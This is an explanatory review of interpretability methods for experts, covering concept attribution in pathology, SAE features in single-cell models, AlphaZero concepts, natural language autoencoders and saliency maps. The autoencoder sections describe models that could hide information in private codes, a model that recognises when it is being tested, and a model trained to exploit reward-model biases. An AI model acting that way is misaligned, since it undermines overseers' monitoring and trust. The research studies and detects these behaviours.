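Eleven terms may be enough when researchers know what to look for, but finding out what a classifier has learned takes a much larger bank of terms, many of which have similar directions. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with SCOPE, a method for explaining classifiers of tissue slides.

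These classifiers divide a slide into thousands of small tiles. PathGen-CLIP-L, a network trained on pathology images and their captions, turns each tile into an embedding, an activation of 768 numbers from the end of the network. The classifier combines the tile embeddings into one slide embedding by taking a weighted average, then uses it to predict, for example, the tumour's subtype. PathGen-CLIP-L can also turn text into the same kind of embedding, so each term gets a direction without anyone collecting example images.

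The bank of terms comes from Quilt-1M, a dataset of about a million captioned images taken from teaching videos in which pathologists name what they see. Lazard and colleagues extracted the noun phrases and had a language model discard diagnoses such as "carcinoma", so that an explanation could not simply repeat the answer. They then merged near-duplicates and kept the 989 most frequent terms.

#### Why similarity is not enough

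The obvious way to describe a slide, scoring each term by its similarity to the slide embedding, can pick out terms for features the slide doesn't show. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, "clear nucleus" might be (1, 0) and "clear cytoplasm" (0.8, 0.6). A slide that shows only clear cytoplasm would have the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity, here the dot product, would be 1 for "clear cytoplasm" and 0.8 for "clear nucleus", so with any ordinary cut-off, both terms would count as present.

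SCOPE instead looks for a small set of terms that add up to the embedding. It uses a published procedure called SpLiCE, which chooses weights u, none of them negative, to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖Cu − z‖² + 2λ‖u‖₁

Here z is the slide embedding and C contains the directions of all the terms. The expression closely resembles the one for training an SAE, except that the directions are fixed in advance and already named. In the example, "clear cytoplasm" gets a weight of 1 − λ and "clear nucleus" gets 0, because "clear cytoplasm" already accounts for the embedding.

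With only two terms, this competition would identify the correct term even without the penalty. The penalty matters when there are more terms than numbers. If "abundant cytoplasm" is added at (0, 1), the slide is also exactly 0.8 × "clear nucleus" + 0.6 × "abundant cytoplasm". Those weights sum to 1.4, while "clear cytoplasm" alone needs a weight of 1, so the penalty is lower for the single correct term. SCOPE has 989 terms for 768 numbers, and λ is set so that an average slide gets about 25 terms.

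#### From terms to the prediction

The classifier's last step is linear, so its output, the log-odds ℓ of a class, splits into one contribution per term:

ℓ = Σₖ uₖ(cₖ · w) + ρ + b

Here cₖ is the direction of term k, w contains the classifier's weights, b is a constant, and ρ is the part of the embedding's effect that the terms do not reproduce. If w is (1, 2) and λ is 0.1, "clear cytoplasm" has a weight of 0.9 and contributes 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) = 1.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about six. The remaining 0.2 goes into ρ.

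This sum is exact for any choice of weights, because ρ absorbs whatever is left over. Its exactness therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is right, though a pathologist might take it that way. Leaving ρ out is a more informative test. When Lazard and colleagues did so, the average AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, so the weighted terms retain most of the information that the classifier uses. For some tasks, though, the usual cut-off for a positive result no longer worked well and needed recalibrating.

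#### How often the explanations were right

To explain a class, SCOPE averages the contributions over many slides, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, turns the list into one to three sentences. Lazard and colleagues tested these sentences on 11 tumour classes with well-known appearances, drawn from six organs. For each class, they gathered features from the literature, and a pathologist approved a short reference description. GPT-5.2 also judged the explanations against these references for precision, the share of claims in the explanation that matched the reference, and recall, the share of reference features that the explanation contained.

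| How the terms were chosen | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| By similarity, for each tile | 0.11 |
| By similarity, keeping the top 25 for each tile | 0.31 |
| By sparse decomposition of each tile | 0.47 |
| By sparse decomposition of the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

Plain similarity did no better than chance (p = 0.58), yet the classifier built on those similarity scores reached an average AUC of 0.88. This is leakage on a large scale, because the 989 scores together carried plenty of information about the tumour, but readers could learn almost nothing true about it from the names of the highest-ranked terms.

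SCOPE's F1 of 0.50 combines a recall of 0.60 with a precision of 0.45, so more than half of its claims had no match in the references. Some of the unmatched claims may be correct, since the references are brief and general. For oligodendroglioma, a brain tumour, SCOPE recovered the uniform round cells, the clear halos around their nuclei, the "salt-and-pepper" chromatin and the calcifications. It also reported cells arranged around blood vessels in "pseudorosettes", which are not in the reference.

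A pathologist graded 47 explanations by the same rules, and the correlation between the pathologist's F1 and the judge's was 0.87. This is good evidence that the judge can rank methods, but weaker evidence about SCOPE, because only 11 of the explanations came from SCOPE and another 24 came from two methods to which the pathologist gave an average F1 of 0.07 and 0.11. A judge that could only tell very poor explanations from reasonable ones would already achieve a high correlation on such a mixture. The pathologist gave SCOPE's explanations an average F1 of 0.44 and the judge gave them 0.52, so the automatic score is probably somewhat too high. Only one pathologist graded the explanations, so it is also unknown how far another would have agreed.

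#### Where the translation goes wrong

The most common error the pathologist found was a term that does not belong to the organ. Some of these errors come from the embeddings. For example, "clear nucleus" and "corps rond", an abnormal rounded cell found in skin, have almost identical directions, so sparse decomposition can easily select the wrong one.

Other errors seem to arise when GPT-5.2 writes the sentences. Lazard and colleagues also applied SCOPE to 26 tasks whose visible signs are mostly unknown, such as recognising head and neck tumours caused by human papillomavirus. There, the explanation listed several features and described them as consistent with a "basal cell carcinoma–type pattern". Basal cell carcinoma is a skin cancer, and the bank is supposed to contain no diagnoses, so the language model probably inferred it from the other terms. A pathologist who read only the finished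 sentence could not tell which words came from the classifier.

Sparsity also loses information. In a separate test with 200 terms on patches of kidney tissue, similarity scores for the correct term predicted whether a feature was present with an average AUC of 0.73. However, an average of 83 terms predicted the same feature. Sparse decomposition reduced the 83 to 1.9, but the AUC for the correct term fell to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If SCOPE omits "necrosis" from its description of one patch, the tissue may still contain some. Averages over hundreds of slides are presumably more reliable, because a term that the method often misses can still appear more often in one class than in the other.

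The quality of the explanations also depends heavily on the network that links images to words. When Lazard and colleagues replaced PathGen-CLIP-L with two other pathology networks, MUSK and CONCH, the average classification AUC stayed above 0.86, but the judge's F1 dropped to 0.27 and 0.22. An accurate classifier therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate description. On slides from another collection, the explanations were about as good as before for lung cancer, but F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for a type of breast cancer and from 0.43 to 0.27 for a type of colorectal cancer.

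### Matching features to biological databases

Biologists maintain far larger lists of terms than any pathology bank, in databases that record which genes belong to which process. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used five of these databases to name features without a language model. He trained SAEs on Geneformer, a network that takes in the genes of a single cell ranked by how active they are. For each of the 82,525 features, he took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and tested whether they overlapped more than expected by chance with the genes listed under any term. About 52% of the features matched at least one term. For example, one feature's top genes were CDK1, CDC20 and others involved in cell division.

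A match shows what a feature responds to, but only fairly loosely, because the matched features had about eight terms each on average. To test whether the model uses the features in a way that fits their terms, Kendiukhov removed 50 features one at a time. Removing the median feature changed the model's output 2.4 times as much for genes under its term as for other genes. A similar experiment on a second model, scGPT, found no such difference, possibly because the experiment replaced the real gene activities with a constant.

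Kendiukhov then asked whether the features capture which genes control which. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off. If an experimenter suppresses one, the genes it controls should change, and so should the features that stand for them. He ran Geneformer on cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of 100 genes. For 92 of the genes, at least one feature changed. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors among them produced changes that matched their known targets.

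Training the SAE on cells from more tissues raised the number to 5, none of which were among the original 3. That looks more like luck than learning. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together, but very little about which gene controls another. The test may be too harsh, though, because the database of known targets is incomplete and each suppression changed only 2.5 features on average. Even so, a biologist who sees a feature named after a signalling pathway should not assume that the model represents the pathway's causes and effects. (Attempts to steer single-cell models, covered in a later section, put this to a more direct test.)

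### When there is no word

Nearly half of Geneformer's features matched no term in any of the five databases. They might be noise or represent biology that nobody has named. Kendiukhov found that at least 95% of them tend to be active alongside features that do match a term, but he concedes that this proves little. Each layer has only 6 to 12 groups of features that are active together, and those groups include nearly all the features, so almost any feature would share a group with some that match a term.

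Sometimes the bank lacks a term that the profession already uses. Lazard and colleagues measured the effect by adding to SCOPE's bank the terms it was missing from the reference descriptions. The average F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.55. For hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer for which seven terms had been missing, it rose from 0.50 to 0.72. Enlarging the bank to 3,346 terms from the same videos did not help. The researchers knew which terms to add only because they already had the reference descriptions.

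A concept bank cannot describe a concept that the profession itself has no word for. The best-known study of this situation is about AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched for concepts that human players do not have.

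Since they could not collect examples of a concept without a name, they relied on AlphaZero's own choices:

1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero selected with lines that it considered and rejected. They then found a sparse vector v whose dot product with the activations was at least as high for the selected line at every step.
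3. They checked whether positions that fit the vector could teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of them. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a vector only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than activations from human games.

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach what was left, as chess coaches often do, rather than trying to name it. Four grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles. They were not told at any stage which puzzles shared a concept. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, identifies the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

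The four grandmasters together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to push a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn move weakened the king's defence, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles and two in the next four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but warn that their description may not capture it. They also compared it with known concepts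 and found links to "space" and "recapture", which give a player a rough idea of its meaning.

The study suggests that experts can learn from a model's representations without a shared word, but Schut and colleagues rightly call it a proof of concept. The grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers ruled out this sort of general improvement for the earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions for comparison. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, and a control group would have been hard to arrange with so few of them.

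A medical version would face the further problem that agreeing with a model is not always the same as being right. The study counted answers as correct when they agreed with AlphaZero, which is reasonable because AlphaZero plays better than any human. Suppose researchers used the same procedure to teach pathologists a nameless concept from a tumour classifier, and the concept turned out to be a staining artifact. The pathologists would agree with the classifier more often, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero, but they would have learned to repeat its mistake. To detect this, the researchers would have to compare the pathologists' new judgements with something independent of the model, such as patient outcomes.

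## Generating free-text descriptions from activations

A language model can also describe an activation in its own words, without relying on a list of terms written in advance. Researchers call such a model a verbalizer. A physician or lawyer can read its output without any training, but because a verbalizer can write any sentence, it has more scope to make things up than the methods described so far.

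### How an activation takes the place of a word

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers before its first layer. To use a language model as a verbalizer, researchers write a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder. They overwrite the placeholder's numbers with the activation they want to explain. If the hospital's model computed (2, 1, 1) for the note about penicillin, the verbalizer receives those three numbers, multiplied by a constant, where it would normally receive the numbers for a word. It writes its description without receiving the note.

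Untrained models do this poorly, so researchers usually train them, for example on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several verbalizers this way in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In one training example, the activation comes from a conversation in which the assistant is instructed to talk about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes in quantum mechanics.

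This kind of verbalizer would let a physician ask directly whether the model has registered an allergy, but the answers depend on how she words the question. Simple rewordings raised or lowered scores by up to 10%, and the verbalizer can make up an explanation based on the question itself. When the researchers asked one why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was about a brand name meant to stick in users' minds. Researchers can also train verbalizers only on cases where they know the answer.

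### Rebuilding the activation from the text

Natural language autoencoders do not need known answers. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced them in May 2026. They consist of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns an activation a into a text z, and a second model, the reconstructor R, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

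L = average of ‖a − R(z)‖², where z is a text that V writes about a

This is the first term of the SAE's loss, with a paragraph of English in place of a list of feature strengths. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

Here ā is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. If that error is 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstructor would score 1. The formula compares only activations, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in the text are true.

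Starting from plain copies of the model doesn't work, because the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then repeats the following step many times:

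1. Draw a batch of activations from a large collection of text.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of each activation. (For the publicly released versions, it writes several per activation.)
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description, and score the description by how small the error is.
4. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that high-scoring descriptions become more likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the style of the warm start. At the same time, adjust the reconstructor so that its copies come closer to the originals.

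The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, but they take a lot of computation to train and use. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation.

### Hidden codes and false claims

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code in which, say, a double comma stands for penicillin. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up.

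To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions and gave the results to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but this is not a sign of a code, because a short summary leaves out information.

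*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar test on an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the rebuilt activation only 2% as far as replacing the description with one of another conversation. However, one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than a quarter as far, and a reader could not tell from the text which paraphrases would do so.

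The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model pick out the claims that could be checked against the original text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rose, so the descriptions became better at conveying the activation without becoming more accurate about the text.

The descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject as the Joseon dynasty but also named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Like this one, most false claims were related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to repeated claims.

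### An invented clinical example

The following invented case combines errors of the kind the researchers report. A hospital's language model reads this note: "74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily, black stools since yesterday." A verbalizer describes the activation at the end of the note, and a physician checks each statement.

| Statement in the description | What the physician finds |
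|---|---|
| Older patient taking an anticoagulant | True |
| Signs of bleeding in the gut | True |
| Takes warfarin 5 mg once daily | False: wrong drug and wrong dosing schedule |
| The model is preparing to advise stopping the drug | The note cannot settle this |

The theme is right, which would be enough in some settings, but here the details matter because vitamin K reverses warfarin and not apixaban. The physician knows that the note doesn't mention warfarin, but she can't tell where the error arose. Perhaps the activation only records that the patient takes an anticoagulant, and the verbalizer filled in a familiar example. Or the hospital's model may have confused the two drugs, and its advice could be dangerous. To find out, she could ask someone to replace apixaban with warfarin in the note and run the model again. If the advice doesn't change when it should, the model has a problem.

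The last statement in the table is harder because it concerns what the model is doing rather than what the note contains. Statements of this kind make verbalizers attractive, but the main objection to verbalizers also applies to them.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain everything the reconstructor needs and still give a false account of what the activation does. They imagine a description stating that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, one could delete the second, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the edit changed the rebuilt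 activation.

Denamganaï tested a simpler version of this problem on 40 conversations. The method used the reconstructor to rebuild an activation from each of two descriptions, then picked the description whose rebuilt activation was closer to the real one. It picked the right description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright" or "hypertension" to "hypercholesterolemia", it picked the right one only 60.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the true rate could be no better than chance.

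Lightly paraphrasing a description increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between activations, more than making one of its claims false. Changing one claim to a false one increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

This test is generous because the judge compares each description with the real activation, which no physician could do. But it may also be too harsh, because Denamganaï treats the verbalizer's own text as the true description, and verbalizers invent many details. Some of the changed claims were probably false to begin with, and in those cases the judge had no reason to prefer either version. The result also comes from one small model and covers only claims about the conversation. Denamganaï suggests adding a training task in which the autoencoder has to tell true descriptions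 from similar false ones.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) replaced the summaries in the warm start with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one (an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70, according to Denamganaï's summary of the results), although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An automated judge found only 7.6% of the normal version's claims plausible.

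Presumably the implausible autoencoder had learned to pair each kind of activation with a particular kind of nonsense. If it always described penicillin allergies as sea voyages, the reconstructor could learn to map "sea voyage" back to "penicillin allergy". Paraphrasing would not expose this, because the paraphrased text would still be about a sea voyage. The rewriting tests described above therefore rule out a code in the choice of words, but not one in the meaning. A normal autoencoder's text seems to stay close to the truth largely because of its warm start, which consists of another model's guesses.

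### Whose knowledge the text contains

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own, so it can write something true that the activation does not contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier methods: Patchscopes, which needs no training, and LIT, which trains a verbalizer on questions with known answers. A standard test asks for simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the input. The researchers gave the same questions to a model that had the input text but no activation. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the model without the activation answered 64% correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has read anything from the activation.

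The researchers then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the model under study on their biographies. Both verbalizers scored zero on questions about these people, although the model had learned the facts. After the researchers also taught LIT the facts, it answered an average of 24% of the questions correctly. But it got 27% right when given activations from a model that had never learned the facts, so its correct answers apparently came from its own training.

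In medicine, this would be hard to notice. If a description of the apixaban case mentioned a raised risk of bleeding in the brain, a physician would agree, because anticoagulants do raise that risk. But she could not tell whether the hospital's model had taken the risk into account or the verbalizer had added it from general knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used small models and did not test natural language autoencoders. The bigger concern with these autoencoders is that they repeat the input. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's analysis, which attributes much of the autoencoders' reconstruction quality to "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt". Such a summary adds little for a physician who has already read the note.

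### Changing the text and steering with the difference

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not rely on reconstruction alone. In one test, they changed a description to see whether the model's behaviour would change accordingly. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The test then went as follows:

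1. Edit the description so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrots" becomes "cheese".
2. Have the reconstructor rebuild an activation from the original description and another from the edited one.
3. Subtract the first from the second. The difference, Δ, is a direction that should lead from "rabbit" to "mouse".
4. Steer with it by adding α‖a‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖ to the real activation a at the end of the first line, where α sets the strength.

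This worked about half the time. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Experts could run this kind of experiment by editing a sentence. A physician could change "warfarin" to "apixaban" in the description and see whether the model's advice changes. But Δ comes entirely from the two texts, so adding it might push the model towards apixaban even if the original activation had nothing to do with warfarin. A successful edit is therefore better evidence that the reconstructor can turn text into a working intervention than it is evidence that the original description was true.

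The edit may also have just made the model more likely to write "mouse", a problem that a second experiment avoids. The model was told to give an odd number, but its instructions also included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. They take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation could equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since either would respond to the steering in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

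### Checking claims about the model itself

Some claims have no text to check them against. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested when it doesn't mention this. No one can observe that directly, so the researchers changed the circumstances in three ways and looked at whether the descriptions changed as expected:

- They compared tests with real use. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, descriptions indicated awareness of a test for 26% of problems, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), against less than 1% of real conversations.
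- They steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested. The rate rose and fell accordingly.
- They made the tests more realistic. An exam question in chemistry, for example, became a message from someone who had just synthesised a compound and wanted help in reading its spectrum. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets of tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

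Together, the three results are strong evidence that the descriptions are related to the activations, but they do not establish that the model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only recorded artificial wording or exam formatting would respond to the same changes. A chemist who read that the model "suspects an exam" would therefore have the right general idea but might have the wrong explanation.

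The researchers also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained to exploit supposed biases in the program that scores its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to work out what linked the model's odd habits. The agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools.

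This shows that the descriptions can be useful, but the source of the information is uncertain. The researchers built the autoencoder from the altered model, so the verbalizer had the same hidden knowledge and could have supplied it from memory, as in the experiments with invented people. However, descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer did not mention the scoring program. This is evidence against the memory explanation, because the choice of layer should matter less if the verbalizer were only drawing on memory. It also fits earlier evidence that features for the program's biases occur only in earlier layers. Building the verbalizer from an unaltered copy of the model would be a clearer test.

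In the most convincing case, the researchers could check the explanation the descriptions suggested. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, which might have explained the Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

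Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. Šekrst and Geld object that there may be no other method for testing descriptions of hidden motives in a real model. Physicians often do have other ways to check a description. They can look up a drug or a dose in the note, and they can test a claim about the model's advice by running the model on an altered note.

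### Training on the results of experiments

One possible answer to the objection is to train verbalizers on statements that experiments have already shown to be true. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026; first appeared November 2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one task, they gave a model the words "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer with and without it. They then trained language models to predict these results.

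| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations, fully correct | Removed hint, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Models were better at explaining themselves than at explaining each other. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own workings, though part of the advantage seems to come from the similarity between the two models' activations. For experts, it matters more that the training rewards explanations for being correct, not for being fluent. A lawyer could understand a prediction that removing the hint would change the answer, and someone else could check whether it was right.

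The tasks were very simple, though, and the best model still got more than a third of its predictions about replaced activations wrong. Training a clinical version would require thousands of experiments on realistic notes. Li, Guo and colleagues say that more rigorous methods must always confirm such explanations when the stakes are high.

### No tests with experts

None of these studies tested a verbalizer with clinicians, chemists or lawyers. Language models did most of the judging, and the researchers checked a small part of it by hand. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and the automated grader agreed with them 97% of the time. This shows that the grader could read the descriptions correctly, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post about their public demonstration of the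 method, Lin and Chanin (2026) call invented content a significant shortcoming and ask other researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game.

Denamganaï's paired descriptions would be easy to adapt for physicians. A physician could read a verbalizer's description of a patient's note, without seeing the note, and choose between two statements that differ in one drug or diagnosis. A harder version would use statements about what the model will advise, and experiments on the model would show which statement is correct.

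Šekrst and Geld propose presenting claims about what an activation does in a separate field, marking them as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them, and publishing the rate of false claims alongside the descriptions. In the invented case, the physician would then see "older patient taking an anticoagulant" in one field and "preparing to advise stopping the drug" in another, marked as untested. The wrong drug would still appear next to the correct theme because both are claims about the input, so she would have to check it against the note herself.

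## Marking the parts of an input that drive a prediction

An attribution map leaves the input as it is and marks the parts that most influenced a prediction: pixels for a radiologist, atoms for a chemist, words or paragraphs for a lawyer. Unlike a verbalizer, it cannot introduce a drug that the note never mentions, because it only marks what is in the input. But the expert has to work out what the marked parts mean. Most attribution maps are computed after training. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reports that explanations of this kind predominate in medical imaging, and calls them a proxy for the model's decision process.

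### Calculating the marks

The most direct map is the gradient. If S(x) is the model's score for an outcome and x lists the numbers in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A gradient saliency map gives each pixel a number, the rate at which the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. TCAV uses a similar calculation, but makes the small change to the model's activation instead of the input.

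A gradient misses any influence that has already reached its ceiling. Suppose the score rises one for one with an input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the score would also be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to the real input:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

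With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score. The baseline needs to be chosen carefully because a pixel that equals its baseline always gets an attribution of zero. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline would leave the air around a collapsed lung almost unmarked.

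Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are parts of the input, and v(T) is the score when only the parts in the set T are present. With n parts, part i receives

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i. In words: add the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the score rises when part i joins.

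Suppose the pneumonia model that has learned to respond to a portable scanner's marker gives a score of 0.1 with neither the marker nor the cloudy patch, 0.2 with the patch alone, 0.5 with the marker alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Credit to the marker | Credit to the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Marker first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Patch first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
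| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A radiologist can see from them that the marker counts for more than twice as much as the patch, but not that the two interact. Separately, the marker adds 0.4 and the patch adds 0.1. The other 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the calculation splits it equally between them.

An input with twenty parts has more than a million subsets of those parts, so programs such as SHAP estimate the Shapley values. Someone also has to decide what to put in place of an "absent" patch of lung, which could be black, grey or a piece of healthy tissue.

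Grad-CAM, which many medical studies use, starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer consists of a stack of coarse grids A¹, A² and so on, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the score y, adds the grids and keeps only the positive part:

αₖ = average over the grid of ∂y/∂Aᵏ, map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The software then enlarges the result to the size of the image, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

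### Starting from a feature

All these methods can also explain a feature inside the model if researchers put the feature's strength in place of the final score. For the penicillin allergy feature, the strength is a · d, so the gradient is

∂(a · d)/∂x = 0.6 × ∂a₁/∂x + 0.8 × ∂a₂/∂x

Deleting words makes this easier to see. The note "allergic to penicillin, came out in hives" gave a strength of 2. Suppose that without "penicillin" the activation is (0.5, 0.25, 1), which gives a strength of 0.5, and without "hives" it is (1.8, 0.9, 1), which gives 1.8. A map would then mark "penicillin" heavily and "hives" faintly. A physician might suspect that the feature responds to the drug rather than the allergy, and could test this with a note about a patient who took penicillin without an allergic reaction.

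In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) computed maps this way from the summed activations of an image network's twelfth layer, rather than from a single named feature. Lake surfaces and grass already scored low at that layer, and they stayed low in the map for the final output. Such a map shows what the earlier layers have picked up, but it doesn't show whether the later layers use it.

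Such maps would be useful for the MAIRA-2 features because the language model that labelled them never saw the X-rays. A radiologist could use one to check whether the feature called "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" responds to the diaphragm in the image or to a phrase in the previous report.

### Radiologists' markings on chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps with outlines that radiologists drew by hand. Two radiologists, who according to *SHAMSUL* (2023) had 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten findings, such as fluid around the lung, on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, to show how far experts agree among themselves. The researchers tested seven ways of making maps, turned each map into an outline by keeping only its brighter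 part, and scored it in two ways. One was the overlap with the first two radiologists' outline:

IoU = (area inside both outlines) / (area inside either outline)

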